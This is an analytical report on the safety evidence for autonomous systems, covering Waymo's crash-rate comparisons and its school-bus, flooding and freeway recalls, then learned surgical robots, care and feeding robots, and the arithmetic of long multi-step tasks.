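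Waymo includes deaths in this category but doesn't publish a separate rate for them, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At least two people died in crashes involving its cars during the period. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. The data doesn't cover a later death in Dallas in August 2026, when a car threw a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

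In the IIHS data, human drivers in four of the five areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-freeway roads. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars were in only two, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because human drivers at the average rate would be in two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time. Waymo's record also doesn't meet RAND's test of 275 million miles without a death.

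### Do other studies agree?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis of Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmarks. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent, although a study of this size could miss an increase in the rarer types.

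That study used Waymo's methods, but Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing the Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes were missing from police records. They reduced 1,692 federal records from all companies to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes. All three researchers helped judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police, and they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

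That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo showed no such advantage in crashes with cyclists, but it had only three, so its true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate.

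The result depends on the researchers' judgement, because they counted only 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the federal data. They would have had to count about 203, more than half, for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. An error that large seems unlikely. Across all companies, the police were involved in only 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor to report, compared with 68% of those they judged clearly reportable.

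Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police records. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million driverless miles, over which Waymo had nine liability claims for property damage and two for bodily injury (Future Transport-News). Human drivers would have had 78 and 26, according to Electrek (2024). Waymo's totals are 88% and 92% lower, though with only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as about 72%. Liability claims also reflect who was responsible, unlike the crash rates.

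### How serious are the objections?

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its researchers wrote much of the evidence. Other people can check most of their work, because the company publishes its mileage by location and the federal report number of every crash it counts. But even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Those descriptions can be misleading. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them correctly, apparently because it relied on the company's account.

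The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is meant to limit how much researchers' choice of method can influence such comparisons. It recommends matching the human and driverless data as closely as possible, including in location and in what counts as a crash, and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while an equal increase from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter. Waymo has published a useful assessment of its methods against the checklist. However, Waymo employees and two of the three IIHS researchers helped write the checklist, and following it cannot make up for missing data.

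Some human drivers in the baseline have old cars, while Waymo's are fairly new. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. When Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found that, across all companies, 28% of severe crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reason to think that empty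 cars explain only a small part of Waymo's lower injury-crash rate.

It is harder to decide whether to compare the cars with average drivers or with careful ones. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a robotaxi service safe. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says that nobody has good data on how far those drivers travel. Even without the correction for unreported crashes, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate about 74% below the average to match Waymo's cars. That seems a lot to expect from care alone, especially as other drivers still hit careful ones.

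The choice of baseline matters most in San Francisco. The table compares Waymo's injury-crash rates for human drivers, both corrected and uncorrected for unreported crashes, with the uncorrected rates in the IIHS study. All figures are per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human baseline | Same baseline, uncorrected | IIHS human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
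| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two sources give almost identical baselines for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's uncorrected baseline for San Francisco is more than three times as high as the IIHS one. The main reason is probably that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but the choice has a large effect on the result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. With the IIHS baseline for San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82% after correcting for unreported crashes, and about 57% without any correction. Waymo therefore has an advantage with either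 baseline, but its size is uncertain.

The totals also combine many versions of the software, so they are good evidence about the service as a whole but a slow way to detect a bad update. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026, so nearly a fifth of the total comes from the following three months. If a new version had doubled the injury-crash rate during those months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from about 82% to 79%.

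### What about other companies?

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The IIHS researchers found 50 crashes serious enough for a police report involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, but these counts cannot show which company was safer without the number of miles each one drove.

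Jang compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. A much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes involved only one vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. In severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common. The rear-end result also held when Waymo was excluded, though the estimate was much less precise. But a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so these results don't establish that other companies' cars are safe.

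Raw crash counts are also hard to compare over time because the reporting rules changed in June 2025. Before then, companies had to report any crash that caused property damage. They can now leave out most crashes with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, but not those that involved only one vehicle or in which their own car hit something. Cruise's reports all date from before the change, and Tesla's robotaxi service began days after it.

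Tesla's best-known safety figures come from cars supervised by a human driver, not from robotaxis. In November 2025 the company said that cars using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system travelled about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of about 0.7 million. The driver must take over when necessary, so the figure measures the software and the driver together, and crashes that the driver prevents don't appear in it. The cars are also newer than average, and drivers choose when to turn the system on. The sevenfold difference therefore doesn't show how safely the software would drive alone.

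Judging the safety of Tesla's robotaxis requires a crash rate specific to them, calculated from driverless miles in known places. Without it, the public evidence consists largely of individual incidents. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that the robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency lists no crashes. The videos may show that the cars sometimes speed near schools, but nobody can calculate how often without knowing how many school zones they drive through.

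## Why can a fleet with a low crash rate keep failing in one situation?

A fleet's crash rate is an average over all its driving, so a rare situation barely affects the rate. Despite Waymo's low crash rate, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. This continued after the company updated the software it considered the cause.

### How an update led cars past school buses

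When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers behind it must stop and wait, and oncoming drivers must do the same on most undivided roads.

Waymo's cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the lights were still flashing. The feature caused this problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

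The recall report doesn't describe the new predictions in detail, but an invented example shows how such a failure can arise. Suppose the old software predicted that a stopped bus would stay put, so a waiting car blocked nobody. The new software correctly predicts that the bus will soon pull out, and the blocking feature responds by moving the car. Engineers would see an improvement if they tested only the predictions, and no change if they tested only the blocking feature, because its code was the same. They would have to run the whole system in a closed-loop test with a stopped bus to find the failure.

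Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date. The car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought earlier cases were very likely.

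Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

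Shared software is an advantage when a company has the right correction, because nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers in 12 days. Because the vehicles share software, one faulty release could also affect the whole fleet within weeks.

### Why did the incidents continue?

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, says the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November. The district complained that five of them came after Waymo said it had updated the software, Claims Journal reported. Those five don't establish that the fix failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. But the district reported another violation on 1 December, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database, and by then every affected car had the fix.

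The best-documented later case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. Three human-driven vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

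The November fix could have worked as designed without preventing this. It changed how a car weighs blocking a bus against waiting for it, and this car did wait, until a person gave it wrong information. A fix removes the cause that engineers found, but the same dangerous behaviour can have other causes, and testing on recorded incidents doesn't rule them out. If the new software handled all 19 of the Austin cases correctly in simulation, it could still fail in up to about 15% of similar encounters. Even that figure is too favourable, because it treats the cases as a random sample, when engineers would have had them in mind while writing the fix.

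Remote assistance also adds errors. Suppose a car always stops for school buses, asks for help with one bus in five, and receives a wrong answer 2% of the time. It will pass one bus in 250 even though its software never makes a mistake. An assistant who wrongly confirms that the signals are active only delays the car a little, but one who wrongly says they are inactive sends it past children.

A company could therefore require more evidence before a stopped car moves off, such as agreement between two assistants. If each is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on average once in 2,500 questions. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the Austin assistant answered "No". NHTSA had already asked Waymo what role remote assistants play at stopped school buses in *Information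 Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a month before the incident. A later set of questions, reproduced in a reply from Waymo, also covers where the assistants are and how much delay there is.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

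That statement shows that the fix did not end the problem. But the period after the fix was much longer, so incidents may still have become less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and schools were then open for perhaps 35 weeks before the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, although the weekly number would have fallen by more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA has marked Waymo's count and the total as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers.

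Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or police officer to record the violation, and the first case in Waymo's chronology didn't lead to a citation.

### How a rare failure disappears in the average

Repeated failure in one situation can have little effect on a fleet's crash rate. In a hypothetical example, a fleet drives two million miles and meets 1,000 stopped school buses each week. A new release then makes the cars illegally pass 10% of those buses, and one in 2,000 of these passes injures a child.

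| Per week | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses passed | 0 | 100 |
| Expected injury crashes | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Reduction compared with a human rate of 3.8 | 81.6% | 80.9% |

The fleet's advantage over human drivers falls by less than one percentage point, even though its cars can be expected to injure a child every 20 school weeks. An analyst who knew the old crash rate exactly would need more than 80 years of crash data to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in crashes, and there would be no rise if no child happened to be hurt. Someone who counted the stopped buses and how many of them the cars passed would notice the problem on the first school day.

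A company can avoid missing these failures by measuring them per encounter as well as per mile, at least in situations where a mistake could be very serious. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded a total of 25 violations, so the real failure rate was probably far below the 10% in the example. But an "encounter" could include passing a bus that was moving or had no signals on, and these easy cases would make the failure rate look lower.

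### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Waymo responded to two other failures in 2026 by first restricting where its cars could drive. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal reported that a flood swept an empty Waymo into a creek in San Antonio that month. As with the school buses, the software detected the hazard but then chose the wrong action, so a test of water detection alone would have missed the failure.

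Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over the flooding problem. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it used weather information and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. A month later, a car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told AJC (2026), the city's newspaper, that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory. The interim remedy had a weakness because it relied partly on forecasts, and heavy storms can flood a road before anyone issues a warning.

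Freeways are easier to exclude because they are always in the same place. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how the cars received and responded to information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. In some of these cases the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others they may have prioritised avoiding other hazards.

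Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, give those zones higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of them entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a different freeway (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their use there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other cities too (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series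 of troubling incidents*, 2026).

The restrictions worked while they lasted, because a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone. Repairs designed after cars missed closure signs in Phoenix did not stop other cars from driving between cones in California, and the software update that followed did not stop the incursions in November. Three cars made the same error at one closure in November, as seven had in May, so Waymo's description of the November incidents as largely isolated is hard to accept. Cars with the same software are likely to respond to the same scene in the same way, so one unusual road layout can produce several failures in a day. Waymo's headline comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it includes none of these failures.

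Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction, with no driverless cars around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A restriction has a downside, since people who would have taken a Waymo might ride with human drivers instead, and five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January. Even so, the request seems reasonable for a few weeks, until there was evidence that the fix worked, because the times were predictable and the people at risk were children.

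### Does it matter that no child was hit?

Waymo's recall report emphasises that no collision resulted from the school-bus fault, and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This matters because a car that wrongly passes a bus but brakes for any child it detects is much less dangerous than one that fails to detect children.

A few dozen violations without a collision are weak evidence of low risk. By the 3/n rule, 25 such violations are compatible with a collision risk of up to 12% per violation. The true risk is surely much lower, but the absence of collisions cannot establish how low. One Waymo car in Austin drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Waymo accepts that passing a stopped bus may carry a higher risk of collision than waiting.

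A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows the limits of relying on the car's reactions. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that this happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The software release behind the school-bus fault is not known to have contributed to the collision.

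Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted much better than a person would have. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so the distance a car needs to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph is enough to stop it from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. By Waymo's figures, a car approaching at 15 mph and braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the child.

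A stopped school bus hides children much as the SUV did, and no camera or lidar can see through it. The law requires drivers to wait so that a child's safety doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts. A car that passes the bus removes that protection, even if all its sensors work.

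## How far have surgical and care robots been tested?

Researchers have tested surgical and care robots with learned behaviour on small numbers of dead organs, live animals and volunteers, usually with a person supervising closely. These robots have no record comparable to that of Waymo's cars, whose rare failures came to light partly because the cars drive so many miles. In hospitals, surgeons still control the operation, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

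### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgeons and engineers commonly grade the autonomy of surgical robots from 0 (none) to 5. The table takes its definitions of levels 1 to 5 from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surgeon controls every movement, and the robot adds dexterity | Da Vinci, used in about 3.15 million operations in 2025 |
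| 2 | The robot carries out a specific subtask under supervision | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue according to the surgeon's plan |
| 3 | The robot performs an entire task, and the surgeon can intervene | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements |
| 4 | The robot performs a whole procedure with minimal human help | Disputed |
| 5 | The robot operates without any human involvement | None |

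*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the autonomy of robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the 49 robots were at level 1 and three were at level 3. Papers do not grade robots consistently, however. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, while the review of FDA-cleared robots put a bone-milling robot at level 3.

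The level also doesn't show whether a robot's behaviour is learned. A bone-milling robot measures the bone's position and follows a plan that the surgeon has approved. Soft tissue stretches, slips and bleeds, so a plan made before the operation soon goes out of date. Researchers hope that learned policies will cope better with these changes.

### Eight gallbladders in a laboratory

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SRT-H, a learned system, on part of a gallbladder removal. Before taking out the gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut two tubes, usually the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the organ. SRT-H grasps the gallbladder, then puts three clips on each tube and cuts the tube. It returns to its starting position after each clip and each cut, for a total of 17 steps.

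SRT-H controls a da Vinci robot with two policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy receives the five latest images from the surgical camera and outputs the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also outputs a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two instructions to use. The low-level policy receives the selected instruction and images from the surgical camera and two cameras on the instruments, and outputs about two seconds of movement.

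*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, lasting about 20 hours in total. Two research assistants recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. In some, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover. To repeat a step many times on one organ, they used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed, except in the final repetition.

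Kim and colleagues then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that it had not trained on, and it completed all 17 steps on every one. With eight successes in eight attempts, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 63%. A robot that failed in one operation out of three would complete all eight about 4% of the time. Counting the steps separately doesn't strengthen the result. With 136 successes in 136 steps, the lower bound is 97.3% per step, but a robot that succeeded at that rate would complete all 17 steps only 63% of the time.

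SRT-H corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In an example on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once until the high-level policy redirected it to one. This ability is a strength, but success then depends on the corrections working. If each correction worked 98% of the time, a robot that needed six per operation would fail in about 11% of operations.

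*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong choice may do little harm while an instrument is still approaching its target, because a new instruction follows within three seconds, but a cut through the wrong tube can't be undone.

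In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments less and more smoothly than an expert surgeon, but took nearly 41% longer. Both used instruments modified not to clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore didn't assess the quality of finished clips and cuts.

### What the laboratory left out

Kim and colleagues describe the result as autonomy for a step of an operation. ZME Science quotes one of them, Axel Krieger, making a broader claim: "What we've done here is really a full procedure." The first description is more accurate, because people had already done some of the difficult work. The table compares the conditions in the training recordings, which were probably similar to those in the test, with the conditions of an operation on a patient.

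| Laboratory set-up | Patient |
|---|---|
| People had already exposed the duct and artery | The surgeon has to find and expose them |
| The organ had no blood supply | A damaged artery bleeds at once and can hide the tubes |
| A third robot arm held the organ still, and the camera stayed in place | Breathing moves the organ, and the view changes |
| A clamp stopped bile from leaking out of the duct | Bile can leak into the abdomen |
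| The researchers excluded about 10% of organs for unusual anatomy | The surgeon has to recognise unusual anatomy and adapt |

SRT-H's "100% success rate" without human intervention means that nobody corrected its movements. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse normally would.

Kim and colleagues tested one change in conditions by adding red dye to imitate blood, and SRT-H still performed well. This shows some tolerance of a new appearance, but the dye did not reproduce active bleeding from an artery. The exclusion of organs with unusual anatomy may be a bigger problem. Even a robot that never fails on ordinary anatomy would need to recognise an unusual patient before placing the first clip, and a test without such organs cannot show whether it would.

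### From dead tissue to live animals

Before SRT-H, a robot called STAR autonomously stitched bowel in four live pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But STAR followed plans from hand-designed software and relied on markers on the tissue, so its results are not evidence about learned policies.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong tested learned policies on a live animal. CUHK (2025) reports that its system pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. The policies learned by trial and error in the SurRoL simulator, then controlled the real robot without further training. Vision models estimated depth and interpreted the camera images, the learned policy chose movements, and a conventional controller used the images to guide the instrument to its target.

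*Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery*, the manufacturer's account in MedTech Spectrum, reports that the animal was a single pig of about 30 kilograms and that the robot worked under "supervised autonomy". "Clinical validation" is misleading because no patient took part. Neither announcement gives the number of attempts, so they show that the system can do the three tasks but not how often it fails. The system was only an assistant, which CUHK compares to a surgeon's third hand.

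The success of transferring a policy directly from simulation to a real robot varies by task. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that compared surgical policies in simulation and on real equipment. Across tasks, the success rate on real equipment ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

A later test went further by using a learned policy to cut living tissue. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on these recordings and used it to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits. The policy completed the operation in three of them, cutting tissue with an electric current.

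In the fourth rabbit, one robot arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control, and a conventional safety program stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished the operation by hand, and all four animals survived the week of observation. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller rather than the policy, which is useful for engineers to know, but a hospital would still have to count the case as an operation the robot could not complete. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%.

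Yee and colleagues divided the operation into four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. A vision program was meant to recognise the current phase, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as a random guess would. So the surgeon selected each phase with a key press, including the one in which the policy could cut. The policy was in control for only 66 seconds across the three completed operations.

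Conventional safeguards also limited the electric current, which could flow only if five conditions held, including a closed cutting jaw and permission from the operator. Yee and colleagues report that the jaw was closed whenever the policy used the current. This is at least as much evidence that the safeguard worked as that the policy had learned to close the jaw first.

Prediction error was also misleading in their preparatory tests, where the policy version with the lowest error was the most dangerous of the five. In a simulator, they allowed more of the policy's vision network to change during training with each version. The error on held-out demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of attempts in which an instrument strayed dangerously far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

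In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a robot did a less dangerous job for much longer, controlling the camera throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs while surgeons operated. It kept the view steadier than a human assistant did. In separate tests of its vision software, blood or smoke sometimes caused the system to misjudge whether the surgeon was working or pausing. Such a mistake is easier to correct than a bad cut, so camera control is a sensible early use of autonomy.

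UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports that humanoid robots also removed gallbladders from two live animals in 2026. Surgeons controlled the robots throughout, so the operations tested the hardware and its controls, not learned behaviour. They took much longer than operations with existing surgical robots, partly because the humanoids needed repeated recalibration.

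### What would justify a trial in patients?

Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies and found no report of a policy trained by trial and error operating autonomously inside a person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation in line with regulations.

Developers can still learn a lot from dead tissue by pumping imitation blood through it, moving it as breathing would, and including the unusual organs that earlier tests excluded. They could also put instruments in the wrong place and count how often the robot recovers. Animal tests make sense once the robot handles these conditions and reliably stops when it can't, because developers need a living body to test how the robot deals with real bleeding and whether the tissue heals.

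Before a trial in patients, the developer should freeze the software version and test it on enough animals to estimate how often a surgeon has to take over. Sixty operations in a row without a takeover would support a claimed rate below 5%, but would provide little information about rare injuries. Surgeons damage the main bile duct in perhaps three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and showing that a robot does so less often would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. That is too many for an animal study, so the first patients would need safeguards beyond the robot's record.

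A supervising surgeon provides some of that protection, but only against errors that develop slowly enough to stop. The robot arms in the rabbit study had a speed limit of 50 millimetres a second. If a surgeon takes one second to react, an instrument at that speed travels five centimetres, more than enough to injure a nearby organ. Tests should therefore include deliberate errors at unexpected moments and measure how far the instrument moves before the surgeon stops it.

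Hospitals could also run a policy during ordinary operations without letting it move anything. Surgeons could then compare its proposed movements with their own and check whether it recognises each phase of the operation in real patients. This open-loop test has the usual limits, but it puts nobody at risk and would probably have exposed the faulty phase recognition in the rabbit study. A first trial could then cover one task whose mistakes are easy to correct, such as moving the camera, before trials of tasks that involve cutting.

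### Care robots mostly talk

Much of the recent research on care robots is about conversation rather than physical help. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews robots that use large AI models. Most are small humanoids or tabletop robots to which developers have added a language model, leaving the software that controls movement largely unchanged.

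Users often like the results. In one geriatric day-care unit, a talking robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 as its developers refined it over several rounds and added a language model. A typical product scores about 68, so the robot went from poor to average. It also misunderstood people less often. The language model may not explain the whole improvement, since the developers made other changes too.

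Most of the recorded failures occurred in conversation. A robot using GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, frequently interrupted older Swedish adults, repeated itself and gave them outdated information. Newer models may do better, but they can't fix every problem. In a study of people with dementia, participants talked readily to a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot, but the robot was harder to use because they had to remember a name to activate it.

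Qiu and colleagues found much less evidence that talking robots improve health. Most studies measure attention, participation or enjoyment. In one study, people who did memory and language exercises with a robot for five weeks repeated fewer words in one of the tasks. This is promising, but it doesn't show that they could live independently for longer.

Researchers have tested feeding robots in small trials with people who need them. In 2024, a team at Cornell University reported that its robot arm had placed food in the mouths of 13 people with various medical conditions. In 2025, Amal Nanavati and colleagues at the University of Washington reported that six people with motor impairments had used another robot to eat meals outside the laboratory. One of them, who was also on the research team, used it at home for ten meals over five days. The robot picked up food in about 80% of attempts.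 Dim light and eating in bed also caused problems, but the user could adjust the robot and finished every meal.

A robot that lifts people has little room for error, because one fall can break a hip. Caregivers generally control the lifting machines in care homes directly, so the machines' safety record provides little evidence about learned behaviour. A learned lifting policy would need extensive tests with weighted dummies before it lifted anyone.

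### Comfort, consent and the ability to stop

A care robot's success rate can hide serious failures. If a trial is judged only by whether food reaches the person's mouth, a feeding robot succeeds even when it feeds someone who is trying to refuse. The evaluation therefore has to record whether the person wanted the food, was comfortable and could stop the robot. Comfort also affects physical safety, since a frightened person may jerk towards the fork.

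Someone who can't move their hands can't press a stop button, and a spoken command may fail when their mouth is full. Testers should check that each user has a way to stop the robot, and measure how long the robot takes to respond. Consent also has to continue during use. A person with dementia may agree to a trial in the morning and be distressed by the robot at lunch, so caregivers need to watch for signs of refusal and end the session when they see them. Few of the studies that Qiu and colleagues reviewed explain systematically how a caregiver should intervene when the system is uncertain.

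Healthy volunteers are useful for early tests because they can usually move out of the robot's way, but this ability can also make their results misleading. Suppose a feeding robot brings the spoon to the right place in 80% of attempts and stops three centimetres short in the rest. A healthy volunteer leans forward without thinking, so the robot scores 100%. Someone who can't move their neck would get only 80% of the spoonfuls. A healthy volunteer can also cough up food that goes down the wrong way, while a person with a swallowing disorder may choke on it.

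## How do robots perform in homes and over long working shifts?

A feeding robot in a trial works for the length of a meal, with researchers nearby. A robot that clears a kitchen or packs boxes has to complete hundreds of steps in a row, and its owner wants to leave it unattended. Some robots can now work unattended for hours at simple, repetitive jobs, but not at most housework.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

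Suppose clearing a dinner table takes 50 steps, and a robot succeeds at each one 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole job in about 36% of attempts (0.98^50). To finish nine times in ten, it would need to succeed at each step 99.8% of the time.

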